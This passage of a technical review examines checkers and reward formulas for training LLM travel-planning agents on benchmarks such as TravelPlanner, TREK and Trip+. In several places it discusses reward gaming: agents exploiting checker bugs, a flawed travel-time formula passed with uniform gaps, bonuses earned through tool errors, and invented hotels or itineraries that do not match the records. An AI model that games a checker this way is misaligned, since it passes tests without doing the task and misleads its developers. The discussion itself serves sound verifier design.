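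DeepPlanning separately tests whether the plan's costs add up correctly, which is useful but does not replace the lookup. Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel rollouts by Claude 4.5 Opus and describe an error they call "fact displacement", in which the agent retrieves the right value but later writes down a different one, such as 150 yuan instead of 100. If the agent then adds up the wrong figures correctly, the plan still passes the arithmetic test.

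The checker can sometimes reach a verdict on the budget even when a price is missing. If the known prices already add up to more than the limit, the plan fails whatever the missing price is. Otherwise, the checker marks the total as "could not check".

### Times

For a visit from *s* to *e* at a place that opens at *o* and closes at *c*, the basic rule is

$$o \le s < e \le c$$

using the hours for that date. The checker also has to test whether the place is closed that day, and DeepPlanning stores regular closing days in a separate field. For a bar that opens at 18:00 and closes at 02:00, the checker must add 24 hours to the closing time, and to any visit time after midnight, or it will reject every visit. Some records contain words instead of a time, such as "Open 24 Hours".

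Many benchmarks also test how long a visit lasts. DeepPlanning's records give a minimum and a maximum for each attraction, and its prompt requires meals to last between one and two hours. These limits are conventions more than facts, since a traveller can spend 40 minutes in a museum even if the recorded minimum is longer.

Flight timetables use local time at each end, and Gulfport is an hour behind Charlotte. A flight that leaves Charlotte at 18:00 and lands in Gulfport at 18:40 takes an hour and 40 minutes, but a checker that subtracts the two local times gets 40 minutes and may reject a real flight. The checker can avoid this by converting both times to UTC, the world's reference time, using the offset that applies on that date. Gadbail and colleagues require the agent to write all times in UTC, so the agent has to do the conversion and may get it wrong.

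Two activities *A* and *B* overlap if each starts before the other ends:

$$s_A < e_B \quad\text{and}\quad s_B < e_A$$

If *B* follows *A* in a different place, the gap between them must cover the journey *t* and a buffer *β* for parking, security or baggage:

$$s_B - e_A \ge t_{AB} + \beta$$

The buffer added to travel time can decide whether an itinerary passes. Gadbail and colleagues add four hours to each flight's duration for airport procedures and reject any shorter gap. But they prompted the models to allow only the flight time plus one hour, so an itinerary that followed the prompt exactly would fall three hours short. They found that 97% of GPT-4o-mini's four-city itineraries and 48% of Gemini 2.0's were invalid, and some of these failures may come from the mismatch. TREK avoids the problem by giving agents a free tool that runs the same travel-time formula as the checker.

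### Locations and distances

Once a name has a record, the checker can use the record's coordinates to test distances. Latitude and longitude are easy to swap, and DeepPlanning's tables use both orders, with latitude first for road routes and longitude first for the attractions near a restaurant. A swap is easy to catch in Nanjing, at about 32° north and 119° east, because no latitude exceeds 90°. But swapping the coordinates of Charlotte, at about 35° north and 81° west, gives a valid point in Antarctica. The checker can catch both errors by testing whether each place lies within a reasonable distance of its city. Maps in China use a coordinate system called GCJ-02, as does *ROAM*. GCJ-02 coordinates can differ from GPS coordinates by several hundred metres, which is enough to matter for a walk between two sights.

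The straight-line distance between two points with latitudes φ and longitudes λ comes from the haversine formula, where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km:

$$d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\tfrac{\phi_2-\phi_1}{2} + \cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2\,\sin^2\tfrac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

Computing straight-line distance needs no map service, but the distance by road can be much longer. Two towns on opposite sides of a bay may be 20 km apart in a straight line and 90 km apart by road. Straight-line distance can therefore show that a transfer is impossible, but not that it is possible. If the gap in the schedule is too short to cover that distance even at the highest plausible speed, the plan fails. Otherwise, the checker needs the route's duration from a map service, and without it the verdict is "could not check".

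TREK turns straight-line distance into a full rule, which gives the minimum number of minutes for *d* kilometres:

$$t_{\min}(d) = \min\big\{\max(45,\; 15 + d),\;\; 180 + 60d/700\big\}$$

The rule calculates travel time by road at 60 km/h plus a 15-minute buffer, with a minimum of 45 minutes. Beyond about 180 km, it uses the time for a flight at 700 km/h plus three hours at airports, which is faster. The rule requires 45 minutes for 10 km, 115 minutes for 100 km and 206 minutes for 300 km.

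This rule is too lenient around the bay and too strict in a city centre. DeepPlanning's Nanjing itinerary allows 8 minutes for a 5.4 km ride and 5 minutes for a 40-metre walk from a shopping centre to a restaurant. TREK's rule would require 45 minutes for each. The same plan can therefore satisfy one benchmark's rules and break another's, and an agent trained on either will learn that benchmark's travel times. DeepPlanning and Trip+ both store durations for individual routes, which makes their transfer checks more realistic but requires far more data.

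### A plan that fails by 50 dollars

Two people want to spend Friday to Sunday in Charlotte for at most 1,200 dollars. The agent's plan has flights at 150 dollars per seat each way, a hotel for 280 dollars and 250 dollars for everything else. The four seats cost 600 dollars, so the total is 1,130 dollars. On Saturday the travellers visit a museum from 16:00 to 17:45, then drive to a restaurant for dinner at 18:15. The plan gives the drive as 25 minutes.

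| Fact | Plan | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare per seat, each way | $150 | $180 | Fail |
| Hotel | $280 | $140 × 1 room × 2 nights = $280 | Pass |
| Other costs | $250 | $250 | Pass |
| Total within $1,200 | $1,130 | 4 × $180 + $280 + $250 = $1,250 | Fail |
| Museum open | 16:00–17:45 | Saturday, 10:00–18:00 | Pass |
| Time to reach dinner | 30-minute gap | 32-minute drive at that hour | Fail |

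The plan's arithmetic is correct and its total is 70 dollars under budget. Only the price lookup shows that the trip is actually 50 dollars over budget.

The example also shows how much the verdicts depend on the details of the rules. The stated fare is 17% below the recorded one, so a tolerance of 20% would accept it. A checker that then added up the stated prices would pass the budget too, while one that used recorded prices would still reject the plan. The museum might close at 17:00 on Sunday, in which case the same visit would fail. The drive fails by only two minutes, and traffic can't be predicted that precisely, so a sensible checker would also allow some tolerance on driving times. If the route service had timed out, the checker could have used the straight-line distance instead. At 12 km and a top speed of 120 km/h, the drive takes at least 6 minutes. The 30-minute gap is longer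 than that minimum, so the verdict would have been "could not check".

The single wrong fare fails two checks, which matters if the reward counts failures.

### Testing the checker with TREK

A checker can have bugs, and an agent in training will find them over thousands of rollouts. The most basic test is to run the checker on plans that people know are good and see whether they pass.

Qi and colleagues built TREK around this test. It has 800 tasks and an invented database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. Of the tasks, 533 have a solution. The other 267 are impossible because a named place doesn't exist, no direct flight serves a required leg or the budget is too small. For these, the agent must refuse and give the right reason. Every task has a reference answer that must score 1.0, the maximum, under the benchmark's own rules. Ten PhD researchers and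 five people from the travel industry rated the reference itineraries for realism, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. Qi and colleagues revised the plans that scored badly or that the raters disagreed on.

The database gives a minimum duration for each attraction, but enforcing it in full would have been too strict, because 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans would have failed. Qi and colleagues therefore require the recorded minimum or 60 minutes, whichever is shorter. They also fixed an earlier travel-time formula that required more time for 300 km than for longer distances. Under that formula, an agent could pass by leaving the same gap between all activities, whatever the distance. The current formula never requires less time for a longer journey, a property developers can test automatically without reference plans.

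Researchers can also test a rule against data. An earlier version of TREK treated nineteen pairs of traveller types as incompatible, such as elderly travellers and nightlife enthusiasts. When TREK's researchers searched the database, they found thousands of places that suited both types in each pair, so they stopped treating these pairs as hard contradictions.

The perfect reference scores show that at least one plan passes for each task, but not that every good plan does, and the 45-minute minimum suggests that some don't. Qi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that every gap between an agent's score and 1.0 is the agent's fault and not due to a strict scorer. Good plans also can't reveal a checker that is too lenient, since a program that passed everything would give them 1.0 too. To detect leniency, developers need plans with known faults. They can take each reference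 plan, change one fact at a time (raise a fare above the budget, move a visit to a closing day, swap a hotel for one with the same name in another city) and confirm that the matching check fails and no unrelated one does. They can also disconnect the data source and confirm that the verdict is "could not check".

Qi and colleagues tested fifteen agents. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, passed every check on 46.2% of the solvable tasks, and Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%. The median was 6.6%, and the worst model solved none. The table shows how often three of the models failed each kind of check when it applied.

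| Check | GPT-5.6 (%) | Kimi-K2.5 (%) | Qwen3-Next-80B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the plan exists | 5.1 | 7.1 | 40.0 |
| Within budget | 5.3 | 8.3 | 56.7 |
| Visits within opening hours | 5.4 | 16.9 | 64.0 |
| Enough time between places | 13.3 | 50.7 | 93.8 |
| Everything the user asked for | 12.8 | 19.3 | 59.7 |
| Needs implied by the type of traveller | 53.7 | 73.1 | 91.2 |

GPT-5.6 gets existence, prices and opening hours right about 95% of the time, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Transfers are harder for all three models. Qwen3-Next failed the check on 93.8% of tasks, even though it had access to the formula and used the travel-time tool on 95.6%.

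GPT-5.6 fails most often on the last row. If the request mentions children, for example, the hotel must offer at least one facility from a fixed list that includes cots and stroller storage. The check is exact, but Qi and colleagues chose the lists, and they acknowledge that the travel surveys they cite do not establish them. Agents can look up the travel-time rule but have to guess what is on the lists. The 46.2% therefore partly measures how closely GPT-5.6's criteria for a family hotel match the researchers', and understates how often the model gets the checkable facts right.

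### Grounding a conversation in Trip+

TREK scores one plan per request. In Trip+, conditions keep changing during the conversation, for instance because the traveller adds a child to the party or cuts the budget, or because it starts to rain. The benchmark has 153 conversations with 570 turns in total. At each turn the agent must choose between writing a plan, asking a question and reporting that no solution exists. If it chooses wrongly, the evaluator records the error and does not score the plan.

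The data cover 40 Chinese cities and include 7.2 million journeys within cities, 309,000 train entries and 38,000 flight entries. Agents search this snapshot through eleven tools, and the evaluator checks plans against the same snapshot. Its prices are fixed reference costs and not live fares. Chen and colleagues first convert each plan into a standard list of timed activities with places and costs. Code then runs pass-or-fail checks in three groups:

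- **Structure:** the trip has the right length, returns to its starting point and leaves no night without lodging.
- **Evidence:** each hotel, restaurant, attraction, train and flight matches a record in the database.
- **Operation:** times don't overlap, places are open, transfers and station buffers are long enough, and the costs add up.

The feasibility score averages the checks within each group and then averages the three groups. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 0.43 to 0.88, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. These scores are not comparable with TREK's 46.2%, because a plan in Trip+ can fail several checks and still score 0.88, and because the scores exclude turns where the agent should have written a plan but didn't.

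The breakdown for Gemini 3.1 Pro resembles TREK's. The model met at least 95% of the requirements on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but only 81% to 84% of those on restaurants, transport and attractions, which depend more on the rest of the schedule. It was also worse at revising plans than at writing them. When weather, crowds or closures disrupted the trip, it identified the right kind of response 90% of the time, but its score for meeting the new conditions fell to 0.60.

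Chen and colleagues also had language models play the traveller and rate each activity for fatigue, time pressure and similar burdens. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.52 out of 1. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro plans they analyzed, 99% had some problem with pace, such as too many sights in a day or too little rest, which checks on opening hours and transfer times do not catch.

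## Combining the verdicts into one reward

A checker for TravelPlanner returns up to thirteen verdicts on a plan, but GRPO needs a single number. The simplest rule is a sparse reward, which gives 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, so its average equals the final pass rate. A dense reward also gives partial credit for each check that passes, so the agent can learn from plans that are nearly right.

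### The Planner-R1 formula

Zhu and colleagues cover both kinds with one formula, which they used to train their Planner-R1 agents on TravelPlanner:

$$r = r_{\text{schema}}\,\big(\lambda_1 f_{\text{cs}} + \lambda_2 f_{\text{hard}} + \lambda_3 a_{\text{cs}} + \lambda_4 a_{\text{hard}} + \lambda_5 a_{\text{pass}}\big)$$

The factor in front is 1 if the plan follows the required format and 0 otherwise, so a malformed plan gets a reward of 0. The two *f* terms are the fractions of commonsense and hard constraints that the plan satisfies. The term *a_cs* is 1 only if the plan satisfies every commonsense constraint, *a_hard* only if it satisfies every hard constraint, and *a_pass* only if it satisfies every constraint of both kinds.

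The weights λ set how dense the reward is. Stage 1 gives all five terms a weight of 1. Stage 2 drops the two fractional terms and keeps the three all-or-nothing terms. Stage 3 keeps only the final pass. Zhu and colleagues trained some agents on a single stage and others on a curriculum that moves from Stage 1 to Stage 3.

A well-formed plan that passes 7 of the 8 commonsense constraints and 4 of the 5 hard ones receives a reward of 7/8 + 4/5 = 1.675 in stage 1 and 0 in the other two stages.

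| Commonsense passed | Hard passed | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 1.675 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 2.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Even the dense version of the reward gives most of its credit for meeting every constraint. Satisfying a fourth commonsense constraint adds 0.125, while satisfying the last hard constraint in an otherwise valid plan adds 2.2.

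The fractions also depend on how the checks overlap. In the weekend plan that ran 50 dollars over budget, one understated fare made the plan fail both the price check and the budget check. A reward based on fractions would penalize that mistake twice, and an all-or-nothing term only once.

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) describes another gate in TravelPlanner's scripts. If a plan leaves out essential information or names something that isn't in the database, it fails the hard constraints as a group. Without this rule, an agent could meet any budget by inventing a cheap hotel. A plan that passes seven commonsense checks and five hard ones therefore earns 1 at Stage 2 if its only fault is a repeated restaurant, but 0 if its hotel doesn't exist.

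"Could not check" verdicts need their own rule. Suppose one commonsense check on a valid plan times out. If the software counts the timeout as a failure, the plan's Stage 1 reward falls from 5 to 2.875. If it ignores the check, the plan keeps its 5, but so would a plan that had actually failed the check. Since the agent didn't cause the timeout, it is probably safest to leave that rollout out of the update. Wu and colleagues do something similar with rollouts that exceed the length limit. The model doesn't learn from them directly, although they still count towards the group's average. A rollout with a timeout should not count towards the average either, because nobody knows its true reward.

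### Groups without a valid plan

If all eight plans in a group for the Charlotte trip are invalid, each one earns 0 at Stage 3. Because the rewards are all equal, GRPO makes no update, whether the plans missed one constraint or ten.

At Stage 1 the agent can learn from the same group. The table shows a possible set of results and what happens if a fully valid plan replaces one of the plans that passed 7 and 3.

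| Constraints passed (commonsense, hard) | Stage 1 reward | Advantage with no valid plan | Advantage with one valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 (four plans) | 1.35 | −0.82 | −0.45 |
| 7 and 3 (three plans, then two) | 1.475 | +0.35 | −0.34 |
| 7 and 4 (one plan) | 1.675 | +2.22 | −0.17 |
| 8 and 5 (none, then one) | 5 | – | +2.64 |

When no plan in the group is valid, training strongly reinforces the best near miss. Once a valid plan appears, the same near miss gets a slightly negative advantage. The dense reward therefore reinforces different plans as the agent improves, even though its weights stay the same.

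The first column of advantages also exaggerates small differences in reward. The near miss beats the other plans by only 0.2 to 0.325, but its advantage is 2.22 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The update would be just as large if the checker had wrongly failed one hard constraint in each of the other seven plans. Variants that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO, would keep the update in proportion to the difference in reward.

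### Whether all weightings have the same optimal policy

Zhu and colleagues state that all three stages "preserve the same optimal policy", where a policy is the agent's way of choosing what to do. This is true in one sense. Every TravelPlanner request has at least one valid plan, and a valid plan gets the maximum from each term at once. So at every stage, an agent gets the highest possible reward if and only if it always writes valid plans.

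But agents in training are imperfect, and the stages can rank imperfect agents differently. For example, a request might state all five hard constraints, including that the lodging must accept a dog. Only one place in the city accepts dogs, and it is expensive and has a minimum stay. The agent can book an ordinary hotel and reliably pass all 8 of the other checks and 4 of the 5 hard constraints, failing only the dog requirement. Or it can build the trip around the place that accepts dogs, which produces a fully valid plan with probability *q* and otherwise passes only 5 of the 8 and 2 of the 5.

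| | Safe plan | Ambitious plan | Ambitious plan is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 2.8 | 5*q* + 1.025(1 − *q*) | *q* > 0.45 |
| Stage 2 | 1 | 3*q* | *q* > 0.33 |
| Stage 3 | 0 | *q* | *q* > 0 |

If *q* is 0.4, Stage 1 favours the safe plan, which never passes, while the other stages favour the ambitious plan, which passes 40% of the time. An agent that settles on the safe plan also stops practising the ambitious one, so *q* may never rise above the threshold. Developers can weaken this effect by giving the final pass more weight. Raising λ₅ from 1 to 10 lowers the Stage 1 threshold to 14%. A curriculum that ends at Stage 3 also removes the preference for safe plans, but only if the agent still tries the ambitious plan occasionally.

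Potential-based shaping gives partial credit without this problem. At each step, the agent receives a bonus equal to the change in some measure of progress, and the measure returns to zero at the end. The bonuses then add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so they can't change which of two policies is better. Planner-R1's partial credit remains in the final reward, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

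The claim also fails if some requests are impossible, as a third of TREK's are. At Stage 3, every plan for such a request earns 0. At Stage 1, the agent earns the most by submitting the plan that breaks the fewest rules, while a refusal fails the format gate and earns 0. To train the agent to refuse impossible requests, a developer would have to reward refusals separately.

Planner-R1's results show a hint of the preference for partial credit. After Stage 1 training, the larger agents satisfied 74.2% of individual hard constraints, and 42.3% of their plans passed everything. After Stage 3, they satisfied only 60.8% of the constraints, but slightly more of their plans passed everything (44.3%). However, results varied so much between runs that this could easily be chance.

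### Dense and sparse rewards in training

Zhu and colleagues trained the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 on 180 requests, with eight rollouts per request and up to 30 steps per rollout. They ran each setting five times for 500 updates and tested the agents on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. The table gives average final pass rates.

| Reward | 8B (%) | 32B (%) |
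|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Stage 1 (dense) | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| Stage 2 (all-or-nothing terms) | 13.3 | 44.1 |
| Stage 3 (final pass only) | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| Curriculum | 27.1 | 47.0 |

The smaller 8B model needed the dense reward. Three of its five runs collapsed at Stage 2, and all five did at Stage 3. The Stage 3 runs may never have started learning, because the untrained model never delivered a plan in the required format and so had no successes to reinforce. The 32B model began with a pass rate of 0.6%, which would put a success in about one group in twenty, and this was apparently enough. Differences between its results under the four rewards were not statistically significant.

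The best-known Planner-R1 result comes from longer training with the dense reward. The 32B model reached a pass rate of 56.9% after 2,000 updates, and the 8B model reached 56.4% within 3,000. The 8B model needed 3.5 times less computation to reach 90% of the larger model's peak. But training was uneven, and in one 32B run the pass rate fell from 44% to 26% before rising to 51%.

GPT-5 scored 21.2% on the same test without training on it. It satisfied 81% of the commonsense constraints individually, but only 23.4% of its plans satisfied all eight, partly because it repeated restaurants or returned to the same city. These constraints are unstated, but Planner-R1 could learn them from thousands of scored attempts. The gap between the two models therefore reflects familiarity with TravelPlanner's rules as well as planning ability.

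Wu and colleagues compared the same kinds of reward on smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their dense reward is the Stage 1 sum, and their staged reward follows Planner-R1's curriculum. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they first fine-tuned each model on successful rollouts from a stronger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 synthetic requests.

| Reward | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) |
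|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| All-or-nothing terms | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Final pass only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Here the sparse reward worked even for the 1.5B model, which is much smaller than the 8B model that learned nothing from it. Fine-tuning is the likely reason. If the 1.5B model succeeds 6.9% of the time and tasks are equally hard, 44% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. Whether a sparse reward works seems to depend less on the model's size than on how often it succeeds at the start.

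The choice of training requests has a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model only on hard requests, it reached 25.9%, about half the 49.9% it reached with a mix of easy, medium and hard ones. They attribute this to how few rollouts succeeded. For the 1.5B model with all-or-nothing terms, switching from GRPO to DAPO, which discards groups with identical rewards, raised the pass rate from 30.1% to 36.9%. For the 7B model with the dense reward, DAPO did worse than GRPO.

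Based on these results, Wu and colleagues recommend staged rewards for small models and dense rewards for larger ones. This advice goes further than the evidence supports. The rewards differ by at most six points at any model size, and the table gives only one figure for each setting. Planner-R1 reports five runs per setting, and its 95% intervals for the 32B model extend 7 to 14 points either side of the average. It also found the reverse pattern, with the smaller model doing better on the dense reward and the larger one on the curriculum. A developer would probably gain more by ensuring that the agent sometimes succeeds at the start than by choosing carefully among these rewards.

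Wu and colleagues also tested whether training changed how well the agents answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The fine-tuned 7B model averaged 41.9% on seven sets of questions. Training with the dense reward lowered the average to 36.7%, while training with the all-or-nothing terms raised it to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that very dense rewards make a model overfit to TravelPlanner.

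That explanation fits only part of the data. The sparsest reward also lowered the 7B model's average, to 38.7%. The dense reward more than doubled the fine-tuned 1.5B model's average, from 11.5% to 24.3%, and did better than the sparse and staged rewards. Nearly half of the 7B model's drop comes from one set of questions. In Planner-R1's transfer tests, which cover other planning, instruction-following and tool-use tasks, agents trained on the dense reward mostly matched or beat the original models. However, the 8B model got worse on two of seven measures after 3,000 updates, so very long training may be part of the problem.

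### Dividing the reward among several agents

So far every part of a rollout has received the same reward. HiMAP-Travel divides both the work and the reward among several copies of one model. A coordinator reads the request and assigns each day a city, a role such as departure or full stay, and a suggested budget. A separate day planner then fills in each day, and up to three of these planners work in parallel.

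Parallel planners could easily overspend or choose the same restaurant twice, so a small program keeps a shared record of the money spent, the places already chosen and the mode of transport between cities. Before a planner can commit to a choice, the program locks the record and checks the choice against it. If the choice would exceed the total budget, the program rejects it with an error that names the problem, and the planner tries again. A day planner can also report that its assignment is impossible, in which case the coordinator revises the overall plan.

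Bui and colleagues reward the coordinator and the day planners differently:

$$J_{\text{coord}} = 0.8\,R_{\text{global}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{extract}} - 0.1\,N$$

$$J_{\text{day}} = 0.7\,R_{\text{global}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{local}} + 0.15\,E$$

*R_global* scores the whole trip, giving 1 for a valid plan, adding credit for soft preferences and subtracting a penalty for overspending. *R_extract* rewards the coordinator for reading the constraints correctly, and *N* is the number of planning rounds. *R_local* scores a single day. *E* is 1 if a day planner encounters a violation within its first few tool calls, to encourage it to find impossible assignments early.

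Suppose the first day of a trip is perfect but the third day breaks a rule. If we ignore preferences and assume a perfect day has a local score of 1, the first day's planner receives 0.3, compared with 1.0 if the whole trip had been valid. The third day's planner receives less than 0.3. Under a single shared reward, both would have received 0. GRPO compares each role only with the same role in other rollouts, so having its own reward helps the first day's planner when other attempts at that day were worse.

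The bonus for early violations is riskier. Repeated tool errors count as a violation, so a planner that makes several bad calls right away can earn 0.15. This is small compared with the reward for a valid trip, but in a group where every attempt otherwise earns the same, GRPO would turn it into a full-sized advantage.

With the 8B Qwen3 model and 45 training requests, HiMAP-Travel passed 52.65% of the test requests. Bui and colleagues also used the same model, tools and requests to train a single agent, based on DeepTravel, that plans the days in order. It passed 43.98% on average. Its four runs ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%, while HiMAP-Travel's runs had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

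It is hard to know how much of this comes from dividing the reward. On the validation requests, removing the shared record lowered the pass rate from 52.78% to 43.2%, and removing the coordinator lowered it to 39.8%. Both changes affect how the agents plan as well as how they learn. The record also still blocks overspending during the test, so the 52.65% was achieved with the help of a budget checker. A cleaner test of dividing the reward would keep the whole system and give every planner only the global score.

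### Tracing verdicts back to actions

GRPO penalizes the sensible searches in a failed rollout along with the actual mistake. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use the individual verdicts to correct this. The name stands for Verifier-Instrumented Credit Tracing. The method works in four steps:

1. Developers split the checker into separate checks and confirm that together they reproduce the original score, including on runs they have deliberately altered.
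2. For each check, code searches the log for actions that changed the relevant fact, revealed it, committed the agent to it or broke a rule about it.
3. The software finds a small set of checks that explains the outcome. For a failed run, these are checks whose repair would raise the score.
4. It adds a correction to the advantage of each action linked to those checks.

The last step is

$$A_{t}^{\text{final}} = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(A_{t}^{\text{VICT}},\,-c,\,c\big)$$

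where *t* is the action and *c* limits the size of the correction. If the log doesn't show which action was responsible, the correction is zero and the action keeps its ordinary advantage. This is a sensible default, since a guess about responsibility could do as much harm as a guess about a fare.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested VICT on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and on purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. All the results below use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

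| Training signal | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Links between checks and actions shuffled | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Partial credit for each check | 88.6 | 78.2 |
| VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 |

Ordinary partial credit provides about two thirds of the improvement, and tracing provides the rest. The shuffled version, which gives credit to the same number of actions but to the wrong ones, barely beats the outcome-only reward. Writing the code that connects VICT to a benchmark took 6.5 to 11.5 hours, and training on these two benchmarks took 12% to 17% longer.

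VICT might help less with travel plans because a TravelPlanner agent writes the entire itinerary in its last step, whereas a WebShop agent chooses one click at a time, so a wrong colour has its own action. In TravelPlanner, tracing could separate a useful hotel search from a badly written plan, but separating the correct hotel from the wrong fare within that plan would require assigning credit to individual parts of the text. VICT also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, as Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because its corrections can change what the agent learns to prefer.

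### Rewards for attention and penalties for failed calls

CARL adds a term that doesn't depend on any check. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, compute how likely the model is to write its plan given the full request, and how likely it would be to write the same plan if the constraints were deleted from the request. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x_{\text{no constraints}})\big)$$

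*R_task* is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how far the constraints change the model's output *y*. This term varies from plan to plan even when all of them fail, so it can guide a model that has not yet produced a valid plan.

The 8B Qwen3 model reached 56.1% on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests with this term and 45.0% without it. These scores aren't comparable with Planner-R1's because this version of the benchmark supplies all the travel information in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for it.

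The extra term rewards the model for reacting to the constraints, whether or not it obeys them. A plan that reacted to "no flights" by booking more flights would score well. The term's weight, α, therefore has to be small, and the main experiments used 0.001. On BlocksWorld, a benchmark of block-stacking puzzles, performance fell far below that of ordinary training when α was 0.01.

The CARL experiments also tested random errors in the reward by flipping a share of the pass-or-fail verdicts during training on BlocksWorld. Ordinary GRPO reached 73.8% with no flips, 66.4% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 50.2% with 20%. Random errors thus hurt performance considerably when the number of updates is fixed. CARL's extra term, which doesn't use the verdicts, reduced the drop, and CARL still reached 74.4% with 10% flipped.

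Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Trip*, penalize mistakes made along the way. Their agent infers a traveller's preferences from earlier clicks and bookings, and its reward is

$$R = P_{\text{action}} + R_{\text{format}}\,(R_{\text{commonsense}} + R_{\text{preference}})$$

*P_action* is −1 if any tool or memory call returns an error, and 0 otherwise. A plan that scores 0.6 for common sense and 0.4 for preferences gets a reward of 1.0 if no call failed and 0 if any did. A malformed plan with no failed calls also gets 0. When Cheng, Shan and colleagues removed the penalty, the agent repeated failed calls in loops, and the share of tasks on which it delivered a plan fell from 96.5% to 86.7%.

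The penalty applies whenever the response contains an error message, even if the agent didn't cause the error. In a sandbox, the agent probably causes most errors. With a live fare service, the agent would also lose a full point for an outage, and it might learn to make fewer searches. A better rule would penalize invalid arguments but not timeouts.

### TravelPlanner scores

The table compares agents that search for their own information and were scored on the 1,000 test requests.

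| Agent | Model | Requests used in reinforcement learning | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, dense reward | Qwen2.5-7B | About 1,000 | 62.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, dense reward | Qwen3-32B | 180 | 56.9 |
| Bui and colleagues, HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B | 45 | 52.65 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | None | 21.2 |

The table doesn't show which rewards are better, because the agents differ in too many other ways. Wu and colleagues' agent also had example rollouts to copy, and HiMAP-Travel had its budget checker. The Behavior2Trip agent, which was trained on data from a different benchmark, scored only 9.0% on TravelPlanner. This suggests that much of what the other agents learned is specific to TravelPlanner's database and rules.

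GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer general-purpose models may do much better, as GPT-5.6's lead on TREK suggests.

Other teams have improved the planning procedure instead. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) splits the decisions into separate trees, one for each part of the task, and reports a 6.67% improvement over earlier methods. The highest scores come from systems that use a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formal rules, to search for a plan. In the CARL comparison, one such system reached 93.3% when GPT-4 translated each request into formal rules, but only 66.7% when Mistral-Large did. It took an average of 245 seconds per request, compared with about 10 for CARL's trained model.

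## What is still left to a language model

Code can compare a fare in a plan with a fare in a record once both are typed fields. It is harder to write code that checks whether an agent's free text agrees with the tool records, or that judges qualities that aren't in any record, such as a comfortable pace or the right choice of sights. Most systems use a language model for at least one of these jobs.

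### Reading tool records in DeepTravel

DeepTravel, the agent that Ning and colleagues built at DiDi, recommends trains, flights and hotels in ordinary text. Its reward comes from two verifiers, both DeepSeek-R1 prompted with human-written rubrics. The whole-plan verifier checks that events come in a logical order, that the geography is plausible and that the plan includes what the user asked for. The turn-level verifier then compares the itinerary with each tool response, so a language model, rather than code, judges even whether two departure times match. The agent has at most eight turns and delivers the plan in the last one, so a plan may need eight favourable verdicts to earn the reward of 1.

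Comparing the plan with one tool response at a time gives the model less to read at once. But because the comparison starts from the responses, it can miss invented facts in the plan. If the agent never searched for restaurants, for example, no response contradicts an invented restaurant. A checker that started from the plan and looked for a record of each fact would catch it.

Ning and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with both verifiers and with each one alone. The table shows pass rates on hard requests, with and without an explicit budget or preference, and the share of plans that human raters accepted.

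| Verifiers used in training | Hard, no constraints (%) | Hard, with constraints (%) | Human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 12.64 | 12.37 | 58 |
| Whole-plan only | 5.25 | 10.76 | 58 |
| Turn-level only | 18.24 | 20.75 | 66 |
| Both | 20.24 | 21.40 | 70 |

Without the turn-level verifier, the pass rate on hard unconstrained requests falls from 20.24% to 5.25%. The lower figure is less than half the agent's score before reinforcement learning, so training on the whole-plan verdict alone made it worse at these requests. This is consistent with the agent having learned to write plausible itineraries that don't match the records.

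The first two columns favour the full system because the same two verifiers also produced the test scores. The human raters found a smaller gap in the same direction. They saw no improvement over fine-tuning when the agent trained on the whole-plan verdict alone.

On a sample of 200 plans, the verifiers agreed with human raters 82% of the time. Ning and colleagues then rechecked the human labels, found that 7% were wrong, and estimated the verifiers' true accuracy at about 89%. With pass-or-fail labels, that estimate is correct only if the verifiers were right every time the humans were wrong. If verifiers and humans made errors independently, 82% agreement would imply about 87% accuracy. Either figure is good for a judge of free text, but far below the accuracy of code that compares two numbers.

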